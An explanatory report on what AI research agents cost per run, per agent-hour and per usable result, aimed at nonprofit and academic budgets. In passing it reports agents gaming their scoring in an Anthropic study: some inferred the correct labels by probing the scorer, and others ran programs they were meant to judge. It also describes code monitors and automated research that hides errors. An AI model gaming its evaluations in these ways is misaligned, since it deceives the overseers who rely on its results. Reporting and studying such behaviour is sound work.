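# What it costs to run AI research agents on academic and nonprofit budgets

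## Research agents and how their runs are billed

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out a research task over many steps. It can search the web, open files, run code and start experiments. Agents that run on the strongest models of 2026 can work for hours or days, and the companies that sell access to those models charge for every step by the token. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word.

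The charge is hardest on people outside those companies. A nonprofit with four researchers who study AI safety, or a university lab of similar size, might want agents to read the literature on a question, write the code for an experiment, run it and draft the results for a person to check. The group's money comes from grants, and a funder usually wants to see a budget long before the first agent starts. How much research labor the group can buy this way, and how that compares with what the model developers can use in-house, depends first on what a single run costs, which is harder to work out than a price list suggests.

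### The agent loop

An agent run is a series of model calls. The group's software makes the first call by sending the model a block of text containing general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the task itself. The model returns some text and, usually, a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file or runs a script. The software carries out the request, adds the model's output and the tool's output to the end of the block, and sends the whole block back as the second call. This continues until the model's output indicates that it has finished, or until the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

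The agent has to resend the whole block because the model keeps nothing between calls. If a script failed at step 12, the model can take account of the failure at step 13 only if call 13 includes the error message. This accumulated text is called the context. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the token use of coding agents, notes that token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of context that each call replays. A run of 200 steps is therefore billed for its opening instructions 200 times.

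### Types of token and the cost formula

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They can store the result of processing a piece of text, then reuse it and charge less if the next call begins with the same text. A bill therefore has three main quantities. Uncached input is text the provider has to process from scratch. Cached input is text it has already processed in the same run and bills again, at a reduced rate, on each later call. Output is text the model generates, and it costs the most per token because the model has to produce tokens one at a time. Output includes the model's reasoning, which is the working text it writes before an answer. Google Cloud, for example, lists response and reasoning under a single output price.

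OpenAI gives the formula in its rate card for enterprise customers:

cost = (uncached input × input price) + (cached input × cached-input price) + (output × output price)

Prices are in dollars per million tokens, so token counts are also expressed in millions. According to OpenAI, raising the reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model work longer on an answer, doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens and therefore the total cost.

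Storing text in the cache costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists cache writes at 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes of storage and 2 times for an hour. OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists multipliers of 1.25 for thirty minutes and 2.5 for twelve hours. Nearly all new text in an agent run goes into the cache, so in practice the write price replaces the input price in the first term of the formula.

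Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for tools, including $10 per 1,000 web searches. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for each agent session it hosts. OpenAI charges between $0.03 and $1.92 per 20-minute session for a container, the isolated machine that runs an agent's code. Most of these fees are small compared with the cost of tokens, though the largest container costs $5.76 an hour.

### A worked example

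Suppose that one of the group's agents makes 200 calls. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens, which is not extravagant: Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens of description to a request. Each call produces 500 tokens of output and the tool returns another 500, so the context grows by 1,000 tokens a call and stands at 209,000 by the last one. The total input is

200 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199) = 2,000,000 + 19,900,000 = 21.9 million tokens

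and the output is 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens, or one token out for every 219 in. Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic sells for long agent runs, costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Without caching, the run costs $87.60 for input and $2.00 for output, about $90 in all.

With caching, the software writes each token into the cache once and reads it back at every later call. The run writes 209,000 tokens (the first 10,000, then 1,000 at each of the other 199 calls), which costs $1.05, and reads the remaining 21,691,000 from the cache. On most Claude models a cached read costs a tenth of the input price, which would make the reads $8.68 and the whole run $11.72. On Opus 5.5 the rate is now a twentieth, so the reads cost $4.34 and the run $7.38. Caching cuts the bill here by more than nine tenths, but as *FlowPlan* points out, it doesn't reduce the number of tokens,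 so the provider still handles all 21.9 million.

Long runs are disproportionately expensive because each call includes everything that came before it, so total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. On the same assumptions, a 400-call run takes 83.8 million input tokens and costs about $23 on Opus 5.5, compared with $15 for two separate runs of 200 calls. A group that can split a task in half and start the second half from a short summary of the first saves about a third of the cost.

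In Anthropic's own worked example, an hour of coding on Opus 5.5 costs $0.58. That figure assumes 50,000 input tokens, which the run above passes on its fifth call, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an agent that works unattended.

### Current prices

The table gives list prices per million tokens and applies them to the 200-call run. Anthropic's prices are as of 13 November 2026 and OpenAI's as of 21 November. Google's apply from 1 December, when a half-price promotion ends. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it on suitable hardware. The prices here are for Moonshot's own service and come from an undated page by Kimi; SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the same three figures.

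| Model | Price page | Input | Cached input | Output | 200 calls, no caching | 200 calls, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $179 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $179 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $90 | $7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google Cloud | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $90 | $7 |
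| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $45 | $4 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Kimi | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $67 | $9 |

The last column counts new text at the plain input price for Gemini and Kimi. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same input and output prices for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, as for Argon.

The last column depends heavily on the price of cached input, which buyers may easily overlook. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical input and output prices, yet the run costs about 40% more on Astra because its cached input costs twice as much. Kimi K3 looks cheaper than Opus 5.5, but the run costs more on K3. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer that publishes its models' parameters, charges the least for cached input. Its *Models & Pricing* page lists cached input for V4 Pro at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak and $0.044 at peak hours. At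 those rates, the 21.7 million cached reads in the example would cost between 48 and 95 cents.

### What research work adds to the bill

The example fits an agent that edits code, where most tool outputs are short, but papers are long. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. If the agent opens one such paper at the start of the run and keeps it in the context, the model processes the paper on each of the 200 calls. Total input more than doubles, to about 47 million tokens, and the cost on Opus 5.5 rises from $7.38 to about $13.

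On some models, the same paper also triggers a surcharge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists double rates for input and cache on prompts over 272,000 tokens, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports the same rule for GPT-6.2 Sol, with output at one and a half times the normal price. With the paper in the context, the last 62 of the 200 calls would exceed that threshold. The remedy is to keep papers out of the main context as far as possible, for instance by having a separate short run read each paper and return a page of notes.

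Waiting for experiments can make a run more expensive. If a training job takes twenty minutes, a five-minute cache copy expires before the agent sees the result, and the next call is billed at the write price for the entire context. Twenty such waits, spread evenly over the run, would add about $10.50 to the $7.38. A one-hour copy avoids this for 63 cents more over the whole run, but it would also expire during a job that trains overnight.

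Anthropic also offers half-price batch processing for requests that can wait. An agent can make little use of it, since each call depends on the answer to the previous one. It suits side jobs with many independent requests, such as having a model grade ten thousand responses from an experiment.

### How much real runs vary

So far the number of calls and the growth of the context have been assumptions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents actually use in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*. They ran eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2, through the same agent software on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public code repositories, with tests that show whether a fix works. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs.

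The agents used on the order of a thousand times more tokens than the same kind of model uses to answer a single coding question or to chat about code, and input accounted for most of the difference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also broke the bill down by stage of work. Cached reads were the largest item at every stage, from setup to final cleanup, in both dollars and tokens. Each cached token is steeply discounted, but there are so many that together they still cost more than the output. In one run the researchers traced step by step, the cost of cached reads rose steadily, and the jumps in cost came at steps that added new text to the context, such as opening a file or running tests.

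Newer prices make output a somewhat larger share of the bill. An output token costs 50 times as much as a token read from cache on Claude Sonnet 4, another of the eight models, and 200 times as much on Fable 5.2. In the 200-call example on Fable 5.2, output comes to $4.00 and cached reads to $4.34, so groups that use the newest models have more reason to watch how much their agents write.

The paper found that two runs of the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, though on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The most expensive task used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest, and expensive tasks also varied most from run to run.

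Expensive runs were mostly no more accurate than cheaper ones. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suspect that models keep trying because they lack a reliable way to recognize a task they cannot solve. Research has many more dead ends than bug fixing does, and the group will pay for the tokens its agents use on them.

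Token use also differed between models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, so comparing prices per token can be badly misleading. OpenAI's more recent *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. None of the model's token prices fell by more than 60%, so if the reported saving is right, the new model must also use fewer tokens.

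Both people and models had difficulty predicting what a task would cost. Human experts had rated each benchmark task by how long a professional developer would need, but their ratings correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32). Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The researchers then asked the agents to inspect the code and estimate their token use before starting. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low, especially on input tokens. Producing the estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for two older Claude models. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the paper, said that "you only see the token costs after everything is done" (Smith, 2026, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*).

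These are coding tasks with a clear test of success, and the models are aging, so the token counts will not carry over to a research project. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. The general pattern will probably still apply, because most of it follows from the loop itself, though a research task with longer runs and vaguer goals seems likely to vary more.

### Writing a budget in advance

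To estimate costs for its grant application, the group has to measure token use. A price list gives the price of a token but not the number of tokens the work will take. The agent's own estimate will be too low, and a researcher's sense of how hard the task is will not help much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports, again for coding, that a cheap probe could predict the cost of a new task and that a more careful specification cut token use substantially for some tasks.

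For most groups, the practical way to estimate costs is to run a pilot of perhaps twenty typical tasks on the model they plan to use and record the tokens of each type. The budget should use the mean cost rather than the median, because a few very expensive runs make up much of the total, and it should include failed runs. Over a few hundred runs, chance differences between runs largely cancel out, but errors from wrong assumptions do not. If the real work takes twice as many calls as the pilot did, and each call adds twice as much text, the $7.38 run on Opus 5.5 would cost $41.

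A hard limit on each run protects against that. Suppose the group plans 300 runs, expects them to average $10, and sets its software to stop any run at $25. Its expected cost is then $3,000 and its maximum is $7,500, before fees for tools and computing. Because accuracy levels off, such a limit probably does little harm to results, at least on tasks like those in the benchmark. A flat-rate subscription also fixes the cost in advance, by restricting use instead of charging for it.

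A group may end up using a different model from the one named in its application. For example, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 is GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs 60% more for uncached input and slightly less for cached input, by TecAdmin's comparison. A group that had planned around GPT-5 would also have to repeat its pilot to learn how many tokens the new model uses. However, flagship prices fell in November 2026, so a budget based on today's rates may turn out to be generous. Requesting a sum for model use, with the pilot as evidence, is safer than committing to one model at one price.

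## The cost of an hour of agent work

A group can set a spending limit using the cost per run, but it needs an hourly cost to compare an agent with a research assistant, who earns an hourly wage. Published figures from 2026 range from about $4 to about $38 per hour of agent work. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted.

### What an agent-hour measures

An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. Nine agents that each run for ten hours make 90 agent-hours, even though only ten hours pass on the clock. The hourly cost is then

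cost per agent-hour = total cost ÷ total agent-hours

The hourly cost of an agent depends on which expenses and which hours are counted. The total may include only tokens, or it may also include the graphics processors (GPUs) on which the agent trains models. Token prices also vary, since some providers charge extra for faster responses. An agent uses almost no tokens while it waits six hours for a training job, so counting the wait as running time lowers the hourly cost. Many agents also start subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task. Counting the subagents' tokens but not their hours makes the hourly cost too high.

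The hourly cost also depends on how quickly the agent makes calls. The 200-call run on Claude Opus 5.5 in the previous section cost $7.38. If each call takes 30 seconds, including tool time, the run lasts 100 minutes and costs $4.43 an hour. At ten seconds a call, the same run costs $13.28 an hour, though the total is the same. Longer runs also cost more per hour. At 30 seconds a call, the 400-call version costs about $7 an hour.

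### Anthropic's April study: $22 an hour

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

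The researchers used two small open-weight models from the Qwen family, with about half a billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. It learned from the teacher's labels, many of them wrong, and the aim was to find a training method that would bring out the student's ability anyway. The measure of success was

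performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

A value of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the bad labels did no harm.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. They then started nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace, its own vague research direction, and tools to train models, submit predictions for scoring and read the other agents' findings. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, including both tokens and model training, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

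The $18,000 paid for one successful team. The researchers also ran a second team of nine without assigned directions, whose members settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Many development runs came before that. A group starting from scratch would have to pay for similar runs, and for the staff time needed to build the test and watch for cheating. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks some agents used. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others, on a coding version of the task, ran the programs they were supposed to judge.

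The methods only partly transferred to new tasks. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second-best recovered 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the original task, where the record was 0.97.

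Wen and colleagues suspect they were partly at fault, because they tried only one simple way of getting Sonnet 4 to state its preferences. One trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' work cannot transfer. Still, the $18,000 bought a striking result on two small models and no demonstrated gain on a model in practical use.

### Anthropic's August study: $4 an hour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a much lower figure of roughly $4 per agent-hour. This covers API inference (running the model that drives the agent) but not GPUs.

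The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals). For each failure, four agents on a cheaper model first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. An approved method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents read one another's scores before trying again.

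For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the methods may have made the models worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the study's check on general ability, because that check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

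Chen and colleagues also hired 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. They were paid $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, so a single idea cost up to $1,200. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. If that is elapsed time for a team of five agents, they used about $130 of inference on average to beat the best human idea.

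This comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They see the results as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

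The August study also tested an agent on a production-grade model, with a better result than in April. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent worked on the production model from the start, so its results did not have to transfer from another model, and the same kind of audit guided its search. Outside groups could not repeat this test because they have no access to Anthropic's unfinished models.

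Several differences probably made the August agents so much cheaper per hour than the April ones. Only the April figure includes model training. The August agents also began each attempt in a fresh session and carried their notes over in a file, which stopped the context from growing throughout the run. Time spent waiting for training to finish lowered the hourly rate further, though it probably did so in April too. If a team used its full 48 hours to test 150 methods, each method took about 1.6 agent-hours, including at least half an hour of waiting. A group that copied the design would also pay for the literature surveys, the code monitors and the models that grade answers, so its total would probably be more than $4 per hour of research-agent time.

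### OpenAI's figures: at least $38 an hour

In both Anthropic studies, agents worked on fixed problems with automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers everyday use by the company's research staff. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14 a day.

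OpenAI also reports that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is 24.8 agent-hours per person per workday, or about one agent running around the clock.

The mean cost of an agent-hour is mean spending divided by mean hours. Dividing $600 by 24.8 gives $24, but $600 is the median person's spending, while 24.8 is the mean number of agent-hours a day across everyone. A small number of very heavy users raise that mean, so the median person probably ran far fewer hours. Mean spending must be well above $600 if a tenth of the staff spend over $7,000.

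The two percentiles are enough to set a minimum for the average. Take 100 researchers ranked by spending. The top 10 each spend at least $7,000 a day, the next 40 each spend at least $600, and the other 50 might spend nothing. So

average spending ≥ (10 × $7,000 + 40 × $600 + 50 × $0) ÷ 100 = $940 a day

cost per agent-hour ≥ $940 ÷ 24.8 = about $38

This is arithmetic on OpenAI's figures and not a number that OpenAI has published. It depends on three assumptions:

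- Same population: the spending percentiles and the ratio of agent to human labor have to cover the same people. If a fifth of the staff used no agents and OpenAI left them out of the percentiles only, the minimum would fall to about $30.
- Same days: if the spending figures are averages over all seven days of the week, but the ratio compares a full week of agent time with five days of human work, the minimum would rise to about $53.
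- Same agents: if the spending includes subagents but the hours don't, the true cost per agent-hour could be much lower. OpenAI counts subagents when it reports how many agents a researcher runs at once, but that doesn't settle how it measured total running time.

OpenAI says its usage data cover most but not all agent use. It counts anyone in the research organization as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

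If the assumptions hold, the real average is probably well above $38, since the lower half of the staff surely spend something. If the 50 lowest spenders averaged $200 a day, the next 40 $2,000 and the top 10 $12,000, the cost would be about $85 per agent-hour. These figures use list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay, but they show roughly what it would cost an outside group to work the way OpenAI's researchers do.

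Over a recent six-month period at OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The cost of an agent-hour there doesn't include the time researchers spent intervening.

### Checking the range against a real bill

Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source assistant OpenClaw and joined OpenAI in February 2026, has published a bill that allows a more direct calculation. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that about 100 of his agents used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests over 30 days, mostly on GPT-5.5. The charge was $1,305,088.81, which OpenAI covered. Steinberger's three-person team uses the agents to review proposed code changes, look for security holes, write fixes and test performance. This is software maintenance, not research,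 but the billing works the same way.

The bill comes to $2.16 per million tokens. One hundred agents running without a break for 30 days would total 72,000 agent-hours, at $18 per agent-hour. If the agents were switched off for any of that time, the same bill would cover fewer hours, so $18 is a minimum.

Most of that was the premium for OpenAI's Fast Mode. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it, or about 50 cents per million tokens and just over $4 per agent-hour. This one setting therefore accounts for most of the difference between Anthropic's August and April figures, in a case with no GPU costs. OpenAI's researchers may also use faster and more expensive settings than an outside group would, which could explain part of their $38.

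The bill also gives a realistic pace for agent work. If all 100 agents ran throughout, each made about 106 requests an hour, or one every 34 seconds, with an average of 79,000 tokens per request. At that pace, the 200-call run on Opus 5.5 would take just under two hours and cost about $3.90 an hour. About $4 an hour therefore looks reasonable for one agent at standard speed, with caching and a moderate-length context.

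A study of agents' cost-effectiveness by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, provides another check (METR, 2026). The researchers spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. A run that used all the money and time would cost $83 an hour. GPU experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so the model itself would account for roughly $8 to $25 of that.

| Source | Cost per agent-hour | What it covers |
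|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | about $4 | Inference only |
| Steinberger, without Fast Mode | at least $4 | Inference only |
| METR, GPUs excluded | about $8–25 | Inference only, calculated from the share of spending on experiments |
| Steinberger, as billed | at least $18 | Inference at Fast Mode prices |
| Wen and colleagues | about $22 | Inference and model training |
| OpenAI | at least $38 | Inference at API prices, calculated from percentiles |
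| METR, GPUs included | about $83 | Inference and experiments on up to 32 GPUs |

People have therefore paid roughly $4 to $38 for the model, sometimes with a modest amount of training included. OpenAI's $38 is a minimum, and heavy experiments can push the total well above it.

### Comparison with human pay

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and METR uses the same rate, equivalent to a salary of $300,000 a year. At that rate, a person costs between four and nearly forty times as much per hour as an agent. Many nonprofits and university labs pay far less than $150, so their ratio would be smaller. More importantly, an agent-hour and a human hour are not the same unit, so these ratios are not a like-for-like comparison.

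One way to deal with this is to measure agents by the human time that their work would have taken. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, did this in December 2025 with data from METR. His hourly cost is the price of having an agent attempt a task, divided by the number of hours a person would need for it. It relates to the cost of an agent-hour as follows:

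cost per human-hour of work = cost per agent-hour × (agent's time on the task ÷ human's time on the task)

If an agent costs $22 an hour and takes two hours to do a task that would take a person eight, the work costs $5.50 per human-hour. If the agent takes 40 hours, the work costs $110 per human-hour, before counting failed attempts. At OpenAI's minimum of $38 an hour, an agent costs more than a researcher who costs $150 an hour if it needs more than about four hours for each human-hour. At $4 an hour, it could take 37 hours for each human-hour and still be cheaper.

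Ord found that the cost per human-hour, meaning the cost of work that would take a person an hour, depended heavily on the length of the task. At the task length where each model gave the best value, it ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 per human-hour at its limit of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

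These models are now well behind the frontier, and Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates that were several times too high, so his dollar figures are a poor guide to current costs. Costs will probably still rise steeply as tasks approach the limit of what a model can do, and research often consists of such tasks.

METR avoids the problem of units by comparing what agents and humans achieve with the same money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both achieve equal improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the human achieves more above it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. It estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1%, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates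 of the effort behind past entries. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

The agents started from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 found improvements of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so the agents' advantage ended after the equivalent of about three working days.

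The exact numbers are uncertain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120 if 1% of improvement costs only $1,000 in human labor, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study omits more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which might do better. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as assistants.

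However, the study shows why hourly rates can mislead. The return on human effort in the contest has stayed roughly constant since early 2025, while the agents made their easiest gains early and then slowed down. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and that further hours add little once they have found those. A group that replaces an hour of a researcher's time with 30 agent-hours may therefore get good value in the first week but very little by the fourth.

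Benchmark tasks also differ from much professional work. A model with an eight-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people eight hours, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that such a model cannot necessarily do eight hours of a professional's job. METR's tasks resemble work for a new hire or an outside contractor who knows little about the project. They are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks.

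Quality is harder to compare. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. They think the risk comes from tasks that have no clear measure of success and whose output people can't reliably judge. Both Anthropic studies were designed to avoid such tasks, so we can infer little from their hourly costs about research that depends on judgment.

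On problems with an automatic score, the inequality can also favor the agent. The August agents tested around 150 methods per failure within two days, which a person with eight hours could not do at any wage. Comparing $4 with $150 is therefore useful for a small nonprofit that has a benchmark to improve and a cheap way to detect cheating. The comparison is much less useful when the work is deciding which question to study. OpenAI reports that high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents write, so even a group that spends as heavily as OpenAI should expect to keep paying people for that planning.

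## The cost of a usable research result

A usable research result is output that the people relying on it have checked and accepted. Its cost includes failed runs and the time people spend finding out which runs failed, so an agent that costs $4 an hour is no bargain if its output is wrong.

### The formula

If a person checks every attempt, then

cost per usable result = (cost per attempt + hours of checking × hourly wage) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

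The division accounts for failures. If one attempt in four succeeds, the group pays on average for four attempts and four checks per result.

Suppose a run costs $10, a researcher paid $50 an hour needs an hour to check its output, and half of the runs produce a usable result. Each usable result then costs $120. Halving the price of a run would cut that by $10, while halving the checking time would cut it by $50.

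An automatic test can lower the cost by rejecting bad output before a person looks at it. Suppose that only ten of 100 such runs succeed, and that a test passes those ten along with ten bad ones. The group pays $1,000 for the runs and $1,000 for twenty human checks, or $200 per result. Without the test it would pay $600. In general,

cost per usable result = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed + (hours of checking × hourly wage) ÷ share of checked outputs that hold up

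as long as the test never rejects a good result. Neither version includes the staff time needed to set up the agents and the test, which a group pays once and spreads over all its results.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives the cleanest measurements, because software can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős' problems, chose the 68 he considered hardest and most interesting. His criterion was that a person who solved one could publish the solution in a high-level journal.

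Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A separate program checked that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given and had not added assumptions.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Since software did the checking, the wage term nearly disappears, and the cost is at most

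68 × $300 ÷ 2 = $10,200 per solution

Adamczewski and Bloom put the figure at roughly $10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved nothing. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all their attempts ran out of budget, so a group that had picked Fable 5.1 would have spent $20,400 without getting a solution.

Epoch AI's bill for Astra was actually higher than $20,400. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405. If the other 65 attempts all reached the metered limit, the whole run cost about $36,000 to $38,000, or $12,000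 to $13,000 for each of the three solutions.

Two successes are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the 68 conjectures are treated as a sample of similar problems, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. At $300 an attempt, a solution could cost from about $3,000 to more than $80,000.

Epoch AI then made more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. The 14 successful attempts, which include repeat solutions of some conjectures, cost about $4,600 in total. The other 98% of the money went to attempts that failed or never finished.

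The success rate depended heavily on the problem. Astra solved one conjecture on all six attempts, at an average of $159, and another on all four. It solved two others on one attempt in three. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it completed 172 attempts and solved none. A group that chose the easiest problem would have underestimated the cost of research-level mathematics, while a group that chose one of the 56 could have kept paying indefinitely without a solution. Although an expert had selected the problems, nobody knew in advance which ones Astra could solve.

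Some of the money also pays for checking the result. Even after a model finds a correct argument, it may have to prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI reports that for an earlier Erdős problem solved by an OpenAI model, the written proof ran to 18 pages and a later Lean version to 1.2 million lines of code. A group could ask for an ordinary proof instead, but would then need a mathematician to referee it.

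Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to work out what is new in it. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions and regards them as placeholders until experts prepare full papers. The $10,200 does not include any of the time people spend on this work.

Another risk is that someone else solves the problem first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A group that had spent September working on one of those conjectures might have paid the full cost of a result that was no longer new.

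### Forty-five potential papers

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to check the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes what happened when two researchers at Purdue University let agents produce as much as they could.

They kept the procedure simple. They wrote a short description of a topic, which could be as narrow as one family of quantum algorithms or as wide as mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a branch of optimization in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They gave the agents a collection of papers, which the agents had usually gathered themselves, along with mathematical software and permission to install more. Then they told the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions, and to treat a publishable result as a milestone and keep working.

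Every result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work, and the agents had to fix any problems it found. The agents were later prompted to write full papers and to write Lean proofs of results that seemed worth proving. Gusev and Bernal Neira started and restarted sessions, chose which of the agents' proposed topics to write up, and provided literature, but they did not supply scientific ideas or correct the science.

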